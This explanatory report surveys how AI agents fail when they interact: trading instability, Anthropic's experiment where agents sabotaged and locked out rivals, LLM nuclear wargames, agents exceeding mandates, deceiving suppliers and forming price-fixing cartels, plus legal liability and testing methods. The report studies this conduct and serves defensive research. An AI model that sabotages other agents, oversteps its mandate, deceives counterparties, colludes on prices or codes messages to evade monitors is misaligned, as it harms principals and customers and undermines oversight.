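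The price stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., and it sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. The sale alone therefore can't explain the crash, which also depended on other conditions, including a shortage of buyers that had begun earlier in the day.

The trouble also spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to trade had systems that paused automatically after sharp price moves, which removed buyers and sellers when they were needed. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, many at a penny a share or less, or as high as $100,000.

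In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed records of individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. The later published version found that these traders' buying and selling followed prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. A check for unusual behaviour in their programs might therefore have found nothing. High-frequency traders and slower traders in a similar role together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

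### Are markets of language-model traders stable?

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models, all now old, in a trading game where people often create price bubbles even though the asset has a known value of 14. In markets of 20 copies of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles, but much smaller ones than people did. In three markets that mixed six models, the price stayed near 14 in two and formed a bubble in the other.

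In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models in a market where the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The models saw an estimate of this value and traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The more random traders the researchers replaced with language models, the more closely the price followed the true value.

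The benefit disappeared when every agent read the same misleading commentary. Eight comments per round claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error then rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This partly shows that the models follow instructions, but it also shows why adding more agents doesn't help. Suppose the part of each agent's trading that isn't a response to mispricing has variance σ², and the average correlation between agents is ρ. With N agents, the variance of the average is

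(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows because independent errors cancel out, but the second doesn't because it comes from errors the agents share. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, the second term was about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were also more strongly correlated.

A shared error can make prices fall without a feedback loop, but a loop can make the fall much worse. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a crash about the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents running on a model that sells when prices fall deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%. The agents in the stable markets traded on an estimate of the asset's value, which worked like the fixed 20 in the two-seller example. An agent that sells because the price has fallen has no such reference point, and its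 sale gives the next agent a reason to sell.

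## How do agents with conflicting instructions escalate?

Agents can also escalate without prices or bids, by interfering with one another's work. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another on a shared server. The company ran the experiment because of behaviour it had seen in real use.

### Three agents and one program

In each run, Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The agents worked from separate computers on a program that ran on a fourth, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

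Only one version could replace the original, so no outcome would satisfy all three instructions as written, and the bargaining range was empty. A principal who asks for Rust may not mind Go very much, but the agents were given only the instructions.

With every model Anthropic tested, agents whose work kept disappearing soon assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's.

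Protection and attack are hard to tell apart in this situation. If the Rust agent sets up a program that restores the Rust version whenever it vanishes, it is defending its work, but the TypeScript agent only sees its own version vanish repeatedly. If the TypeScript agent then sets up a similar program, each agent has what looks like proof that the other is hostile, and a reason to try something stronger. In Anthropic's runs, the agents went on to shut down one another's programs, pass off their own programs as a rival's, and lock rivals out of the server.

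Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In runs that ended by force, one agent had locked the others out. In runs that ended in passivity, all agents but one had given up and refused to take part, which left the program to the most stubborn agent. In runs that ended in a truce, every agent had agreed to a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never settled. Dozens of their runs were still unresolved after four hours, whereas most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two.

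Agents could reach truces once they realised that the others were following different instructions rather than attacking them. In many of these runs, they left apologies in the shared files, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Some Mythos 5 agents instead settled the conflict with a contest between the three versions.

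### Why stronger models still used force

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. Mythos 5 agents also began by assuming bad intent and resorting to sabotage. According to Anthropic, the Mythos models often succeeded in locking the others out before they made peace. In some runs, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a live system, even an hour's lockout could do damage that a later truce would not undo.

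A stronger model is better able to work out why its files keep changing, but it can also lock other agents out faster and more reliably. An agent may still use force after recognising the harm. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

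Anthropic suspects that two things decide whether agents can settle such a conflict by themselves. One is whether a model considers what the others are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating in the name of their instructions. The other is autonomy, which Anthropic describes as dual-use. Companies want agents that get past obstacles without asking for help, but such agents can mistake another agent's work for an obstacle. They also need the judgement to stop and ask when the situation is ambiguous.

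Anderson also sees overeagerness in these results. He expects that as companies train agents harder to get results, smaller mistakes could cause conflicts, even where everyone is supposed to cooperate. Making agents more yielding wouldn't fully solve this, because other agents could exploit them or draw them into schemes. Training agents to resist exploitation can also backfire. In Vending Bench Arena, the simulated business contest, Claude threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

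That result suggests that the differences between models in Anthropic's experiment may come from how Anthropic trained each model as much as from how capable it is. The experiment can't separate the two, because newer models differ from older ones in both. It also can't test Anthropic's explanation directly, which would take runs in which, for example, the agents knew from the start that others might have conflicting instructions, or were told to stop and ask if their work disappeared.

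The three agents were also always copies of one model. Copies may make the same mistakes, but they may also find it easier to guess one another's reasons and agree on a truce. Agents from different companies could do better or worse. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test their agents against one another's. Anthropic built the conflict into every run, so the results don't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

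### Models in charge of states

SIPRI also describes how a similar spiral could start between two countries' cyber agents. Each gives the other a reason to escalate as the attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through defences sooner and the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than waiting. The example is hypothetical, but researchers have put language models in charge of invented states since at least 2024.

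In the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), agents built on models that are now old made military and foreign policy decisions for invented nations. They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model showed some initial escalation, although peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones. In rare cases the agents used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds that some models fell into arms races, and that escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

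In a newer and more detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intention. Both sides then acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic and military pressure to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Nine games had no deadline other than a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

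Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than cities, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model chose any of them across more than 600 moves, even when it was losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

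Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its most extreme move was typically to position tactical nuclear weapons near the front. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have judged it restrained. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

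### Did the scenarios force the result?

Payne's rules favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A threat against cities had its full effect only once either side had used a nuclear weapon. A game could end in territorial victory, surrender, mutual all-out war or a decision on territory when time ran out, but not in a negotiated settlement. A side that conceded therefore lost territory and got nothing in return, so the models' refusal to concede may partly show that they understood the game.

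The storylines encouraged escalation. In one, hesitation meant "total annihilation" and failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, allies would change sides if their leader backed down.

Payne also built in accidents, giving any nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme step. A LessWrong forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that each model's totals include them. Some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidents, because three extra steps are enough to turn positioning a weapon into using it.

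Another possible cause is the models' training data. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, while few authors have written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. The paper argues that games between models therefore show how models behave, not how human leaders would. This is a serious objection to using the results in nuclear policy, but it matters less for studying how agents treat one another.

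But neither the rules nor the reading can fully explain the escalation, because models behaved very differently under the same conditions. In the story about wavering allies, GPT-5.2 never went past a warning when playing against itself, while Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities in a 16-turn game.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the goal matters most in whether agents escalate. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. In the first version, both sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides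 defused the crisis without even a demonstration. In the third, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

They ran each version only a few times, so chance may have affected the results. Their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. To find out, they propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the choice of moves separately.

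The wording of a scenario can change what models choose even when the strategic situation stays the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a decision in which launching was always the best move under the rules. Some recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Models may therefore escalate more readily in simulated crises than in ones they take to be real.

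### Misread intentions

Anthropic's agents mistook a clash of instructions for hostility. The accidents in Payne's study created a similar problem, because the other side saw a sudden escalation and could not tell that it was accidental. The side responsible could have explained the accident in its public statement, but some models planned to exploit the confusion. One Claude agent reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

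Models also made the opposite mistake of underestimating how far an opponent would escalate. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns and repeatedly failed to carry out its threats. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted an attack with conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Telling agents to assume good faith would have helped in Anthropic's experiment, but it would have made Gemini's error worse.

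### When does a promise of restraint help?

A much simpler game shows why agents might attack without any sign of hostility. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin let two agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it did nothing while the other attacked. The game ended after any attack or after ten periods, but the agents didn't know how many periods there would be.

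Peace is better for both agents than mutual attack, but an agent that expects an attack should attack too. Almost all the wars began in the first period, before either agent had done anything threatening. Many agents justified a first strike as a precaution. Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81.3%. Part of that increase came simply from having one more agent that could start a war.

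Wars were less common when the agents could send public messages, but probably not because they talked one another out of attacking. Messages became visible only in the next period, after nearly all the wars had started, so the difference must have arisen before the agents had read anything from each other. Perhaps they expected to build trust later, or perhaps the mention of messages made cooperation seem more natural.

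Talking doesn't always prevent conflict between agents. Anthropic's agents could communicate while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They still all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

A believable signal of restraint can even invite an attack. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents believed it and escalated because they expected no strong response. Any territory one side gained was lost by the other, so a rival had little reason to show restraint in return. In Chupilkin's game, by contrast, both sides do better if they both hold back. Anthropic's agents were closer to this case, because their fight was making the program unusable for all of them. They could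 leave one another notes, but an agent that had passed off its programs as a rival's had given the others a reason to distrust its notes.

### Instructions without an exit

All these agents had a goal, but few had an acceptable way to stop before reaching it. Anthropic told each agent which language to use but, as far as its account shows, didn't tell it what to do if someone else wanted a different one. League and Dawson's states compromised until Red's instructions ruled that out. In Payne's games, even a side that wanted a settlement had no way to get one.

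A time limit isn't a substitute for such an exit, although a fixed closing time can cut a bidding war short. When Chupilkin told the agents that the game had exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. In the tenth period, an agent has no future peace to protect, so it should attack. Each agent can predict this and has a reason to attack in the ninth period, then in the eighth, and so on back to the first.

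A principal could give its agent a better way out by instructing it to stop and report when another agent appears to have a conflicting task, and by stating clearly that stopping counts as doing the job. Many of Anthropic's agents eventually did something like this on their own, but only after the sabotage. None of these experiments tested whether such an instruction would have prevented the sabotage. An agent might also ignore the instruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem.

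## How do agents agree on things their principals never authorised?

Agents that avoid deadlock and escalation can still fail by reaching an agreement their principals never authorised. This happens in four ways. An agent may go beyond its mandate. It may misread its mandate or follow a version that its principal has since changed. It may take steps that the mandate allows individually but that together produce a result the principal would have refused. Or several agents may find a joint plan that serves all their stated goals but breaks a rule, as when sellers' agents fix prices.

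### Going beyond the mandate

Some of Zhu and colleagues' buyer agents overspent, which a simple check can prevent. It is harder to catch an agent that gives away something its principal never thought to limit.

In several runs of Anthropic's sabotage experiment, Mythos 5 agents ended their conflict by agreeing, without their users' authorisation, to test the performance of the Rust, Go and TypeScript versions of the program and let the winner take over. In one case Anthropic describes, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and gave up what their users had asked for.

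A performance contest is much better than sabotage, and the users might have accepted it if someone had asked them. But a user may want Go because the staff know it, and a performance test doesn't address that reason. An instruction to rewrite a program in Go doesn't obviously authorise an agent to agree to give up Go if it loses the test.

Agents can also reach acceptable terms by deceiving the other party. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid a supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. Any discount it won this way would pass a budget check. But in most legal systems, a seller who agreed because of a false statement may be able to cancel the contract,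 so the principal could lose the deal.

### Acting on an old or misread mandate

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an agent that follows an outdated limit. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over several days, and in that time the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in the system that stores its agents' permissions. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000.

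Suppose the buyer's agent agrees to a price of $16,000. That is $4,000 below the outdated $20,000 limit it is still using, but $6,000 above the current limit of $10,000. The seller's agent has no information about either limit. A test of the buyer's agent with a fixed limit would have missed this fault, which appears only when the limit changes during a negotiation.

Checking the limit again just before closing would prevent most such cases, but the company could still cut the limit between the check and the acceptance, even if they are only thirty seconds apart. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. To close it, one system has to check the limit and send the acceptance as a single step, so that the limit can't change in between. When the limit drops, the company also has to withdraw any open offer that exceeds it, such as an earlier offer of $16,000,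 because the seller can still accept it.

An up-to-date mandate can still fail if the two sides interpret the deal differently. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order form that lists coffee, a quantity of 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags for 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates for 3 July. Every field is valid, and both agents would report success.

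Often the principal's instructions are incomplete. In Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them without asking anyone to approve a purchase, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One employee's agent judged his taste very well but evidently didn't know what he owned, and bought him the same snowboard he already had.

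### When permitted steps add up

Suppose a cleaning company uses 200 boxes of gloves a month. It lets its agent pay up to 10 a box, order up to 500 boxes a month in case a big job comes in, and sign contracts of up to 12 months in case a good long-term price is offered. The owner would never want to owe one supplier more than 10,000, but hasn't told the agent this because no order has ever come close. The agent's task is to get the lowest price per box, and the supplier's agent offers discounts for larger commitments.

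| Stage | Price per box | Boxes a month | Months | Total commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | 10 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Discount for volume | 9 | 500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Discount for a long contract | 7.50 | 500 | 12 | 45,000 |

Every row is within all three limits, and the price falls at each step. Yet the final contract commits the company to 45,000, four and a half times what the owner would risk. A year's supply of the gloves the company uses would have cost 24,000 even at the full price of 10.

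The trouble is that the owner limited each term separately but cares about their product. Together, the three limits allow a commitment of 10 × 500 × 12 = 60,000. The mandate needs one more condition:

price × boxes per month × months ≤ 10,000.

The agent could still buy 500 boxes a month for two months at 9, or 200 a month for five months at 10. Checking each term separately would never find the problem, however strict the checking program.

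An agent can also exceed its authority across separate deals. If it runs two negotiations at once under a single limit of 10,000, it may close each at 8,000, since each looks affordable until the other closes. Setting aside the amount of each offer when the agent makes it would prevent this.

An agent that isn't allowed to make payments may ask one that is, and the second may treat the request as already approved. This is an old security problem known as the confused deputy. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. They recommend checking at every privileged action whether the principal has authorised it, not just at the start of the task.

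### Agreeing to fix prices

In the cases so far, at least one principal loses. When sellers' agents fix prices, the principals usually gain and their customers pay more, so the principals have less reason to look for the problem.

Suppose four sellers each buy an item for 10, sell it for 15 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 125 a round. A seller that charges 14.99 instead gets all 100 customers and earns 499 a round until the others respond. If they drop their price to 10 for good, nobody earns anything after that.

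Undercutting therefore pays only for a seller that cares little about the future. Let each seller value a unit of profit in the next round at δ times a unit now, with δ below 1. If n sellers share a total profit of π per round, keeping to the high price is worth

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ))

to each of them, while undercutting earns about π once. The high price can last if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so larger groups should find it harder to keep prices up.

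Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private message channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

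The messages are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competition also drives sellers of identical goods to charge the same price, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were. Older pricing software offers some support from a real market. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins in markets with two or three stations rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, which had no way to message each other.

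An experiment before Anthropic's also found language models forming cartels. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes eight-round auctions in which the agents could message each other. All the models tested used the messages to agree on price floors and enforce them, although no prompt had suggested it.

#### Cartels among vending machines

The most detailed record comes from Vending-Bench Arena, the version of Andon Labs' vending machine test in which several models run competing machines at the same location. Each model tries to finish the year with the most money, and they can email one another. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

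A later series pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottle of water that cost $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, Sol broke the agreement by cutting its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

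A one-cent price cut had captured all of a rival's trade, as in the four-seller example. Such cheating was common, and Opus 5 alone broke 11 agreements with its competitors. It also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offering discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it and threatening a price war if they refused. It planned to install a second machine although the rules allowed only one, which would have directly exceeded its mandate.

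Models seem to differ widely in how readily they collude. In five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 started a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though with so few runs the gap could be due to chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of them were about coordination.

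In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An instruction not to fix prices would only have repeated a rule the model had already stated.

Collusion hasn't steadily risen or fallen with each new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models had. Its successor, Opus 5, proposed or joined them in all six of its Arena games. In September 2026, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 had considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never taken part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which played in the same four games, didn't collude either. A company that has checked its pricing agent for collusion would therefore need to repeat the check whenever it changes the model.

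All three of these newer models still deceived suppliers, so their refusal to collude didn't reflect general honesty. It is also unclear how they would behave with real customers. A model that thinks it is playing a game may misbehave more than it would in a real shop, while one that suspects a safety test may misbehave less. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

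Reading agents' messages is the obvious way to catch explicit cartels, but Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor detects, because this could reward them for coordinating silently or in code. They cite an experiment by Buscemi and colleagues in which GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed simple signals of the kind such a code would need.

### Who has to honour the agreement?

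A negotiator can bind their principal to a deal that breaks a private limit the principal set. If a company presents an employee as its buyer, and the seller has no reason to doubt the employee's authority, the company usually has to honour the purchase. A program isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. But courts have mostly treated a program's output as the act of whoever uses it, so the user tends to be bound too.

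The leading case on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 was a trading firm that used a program to buy and sell cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, a mistake by Quoine left the exchange with almost no ordinary offers. B2C2's program had a fallback price for this situation of 10 bitcoins per unit of the currency ether. The exchange's software bought ether at about that price for customers whose positions it was closing. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins, so those customers paid roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

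B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Quoine had argued that the trades rested on a mistake, but that defence depended on what B2C2 knew, and a program doesn't know anything. The majority therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind, and found that he had not set the fallback price in order to profit from someone's mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

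The programs in that case were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Someone who sets up a language-model agent is much less able to predict what it will agree to. Examining that person's state of mind may reveal nothing about a particular deal, so it is uncertain how well the majority's test would work for today's agents.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, gave a more general answer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. An automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. But the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The model law has legal force only where a country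 adopts it.

The company that paid $16,000 for servers would probably have to honour the deal under any of these approaches, because the price was ordinary and the seller had no way of knowing about the corrected limit. If the agent had instead paid $16,000 for a $160 cable, the company could get out of the deal under either the dissenting judge's test or the model law's provision. Under the majority's test, the result would depend on what the programmer of the seller's agent had in mind.

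Almost every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, which recognises contracts that two programs form even if no person knows the terms. So Anthropic went too far, as regards contracts, when it wrote after Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The Act mostly leaves open whether a principal who has to honour a bad deal can recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent.

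#### Responsibility for price-fixing

Antitrust law differs because the agreement itself is the offence. In the United States, charging the same price as a competitor is legal unless the two have agreed to do so. Emails proposing a floor of $2.15 would be strong evidence of an agreement, while silently matching prices from a public list might not be enough. It is less clear whether two companies have agreed on anything when their agents did so without any person knowing.

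A California law that took effect in January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Another, which took effect the same month, forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The second law is aimed at pricing tools shared by several companies, and it isn't obvious how it would apply to competitors whose separate agents run on the same language model.

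Shared tools have already led to a major US case. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2025) reports that the department first investigated the conduct as a criminal matter. RealPage settled, agreeing to change certain practices and accept a monitor, but admitted no wrongdoing.

### How much freedom should an agent have?

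A principal could avoid many of these failures by restricting its agent to a fixed list of terms, but people delegate partly to get deals they hadn't thought of. Suppose the bicycle's seller wants at least 60 and the buyer values it at 50, so no price would suit both. The buyer also has an unused child seat worth 5 to the buyer and 20 to the seller. If the buyer offers 43 and the seat, the buyer gives up 48 for a bicycle worth 50, and the seller receives 63 for something worth 60. An agent that may discuss only the price of the bicycle would never find this deal.

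In Project Deal, agents agreed to things their principals had not authorised. One agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and another accepted for its own principal after a long exchange in which one of the agents invented a story about moving into a new home. The two people kept the appointment anyway. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. On average, they rated the deals' fairness to the two sides close to the middle of the scale.

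These results come from volunteers at an AI company, which gave each of them $100 to spend in a market where the median price was $12. At that scale, buying a duplicate snowboard does little harm. Giving agents the same freedom would be much riskier in a contract like the one for gloves, and Anthropic says the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world.

The cleaning company's owner, facing a bill of 45,000 for gloves, would want a firmer limit. A mandate can restrict what an agent may sign while leaving it free to look for and discuss any terms. For example, the agent might be free to commit to one-off purchases up to a total amount, but have to ask its principal before agreeing to anything that creates a continuing obligation, trades away something not on a list, or abandons the task. The buyer's agent could then discover the swap for the child seat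 and ask about it. The Go agent could propose a performance contest, but only its user could agree to be bound by the result.

This line works less well for the other failures. The owner of the duplicate snowboard needed an agent that knew more about him, and a tighter limit would have prevented the purchase only by also blocking ones he wanted. A principal can forbid its agent to discuss prices with competitors, but the agent might do it anyway, as Fable 5 considered doing even after calling it illegal. Silent price-matching is even harder to rule out in a mandate, because a seller's agent has good reasons to read competitors' public prices, and each price it sets may be lawful on its own.

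## How does a dry run find these failures before deployment?

A dry run has the agent negotiate or bid against a counterparty before anything is at stake, which can expose failures in a mandate that seemed complete when it was written.

### Setting up the rehearsal

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, divides testing into four stages: simplified simulations, a sandbox (a realistic but fully isolated copy of the working environment), a small live pilot with extra human supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. A dry run covers the first two. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the guide recommends finding out why before going further.

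The tester first fixes and records everything that shapes an agent's behaviour: the model and its version, the prompt, the tools, the memory and the mandate. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively produces a different agent. They also suggest deliberately rewording prompts without changing their meaning. If the group then behaves very differently, a good result with the original wording may have been luck.

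Next, the tester replaces every tool that can spend money or commit the principal with a stand-in. When the agent accepts an offer, the stand-in logs the full terms and returns what the real tool would, such as an order number. Email needs a stand-in too, because a message accepting an offer can create a contract. Tools that only look up information, such as prices, can usually stay connected.

The agent then needs counterparties. Copies of the agent reveal collisions like those in the dining philosophers problem, while agents built on other companies' models are closer to what it will meet in practice. A script that repeats one price forever tests whether the agent eventually walks away or first concedes beyond its limit. A deliberately faulty counterparty might contradict itself, misplace a decimal point or stop answering. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024) includes greedy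 and adversarial players in its research game for similar reasons. Reid and colleagues also recommend interrupting messages or tools partway through, because deliberate disruption exposes rare failures better than repeating a normal run many times.

Before starting, the tester lists the invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, whatever the agents write to each other. For a buyer's agent, one invariant might be that its purchases and open offers together never exceed its budget, and another might be that every negotiation ends by its deadline. In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining protocol, the deadline cannot change once talks begin. The protocol also has a rule against thrashing, under which an agent may not worsen its own terms twice in a row without giving a reason. Ordinary software can check all of these conditions without interpreting the conversation.

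One run is not enough because a language model's output is partly random, so the same set-up can produce a deal in one run and a loop in the next. Testers therefore run each pairing many times, using a different seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) each time if the model's provider lets them set it. A loop that occurs in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. It takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

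### Two agents that pass alone and loop together

Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to 80 in total for one bicycle, and a seller's agent may accept 60 or more. Each accepts any price at least as good for its side as the one it was about to name. Otherwise they follow these rules:

- The buyer's agent opens at 50 and raises its offer by 4 at a time. If the seller answers a raise with a cut of less than 4, the buyer's agent returns to 50 and starts again.
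- The seller's agent opens at 95 and cuts its price by 3 after each raise. If the buyer withdraws an offer, the seller's agent returns to 95.

Both rules protect against an opponent who takes concessions and gives little back, and both agents pass when tested alone. Against a script that starts at 95 and cuts its price by 5 each round, the buyer's agent closes at 70. Against a script that starts at 50 and raises its offer by 5 each round, the seller's agent closes at 80. When the two agents meet each other, the log looks like this:

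| Round | Buyer's offer | Seller's price | Gap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 95 | 45 | |
| 2 | 54 | 92 | 38 | |
| 3 | 50 | 95 | 45 | Repeated state |
| 4 | 54 | 92 | 38 | Repeated state |
| 5 | 50 | 95 | 45 | Repeated state |
| 6 | 54 | 92 | 38 | Repeated state, no narrowing |

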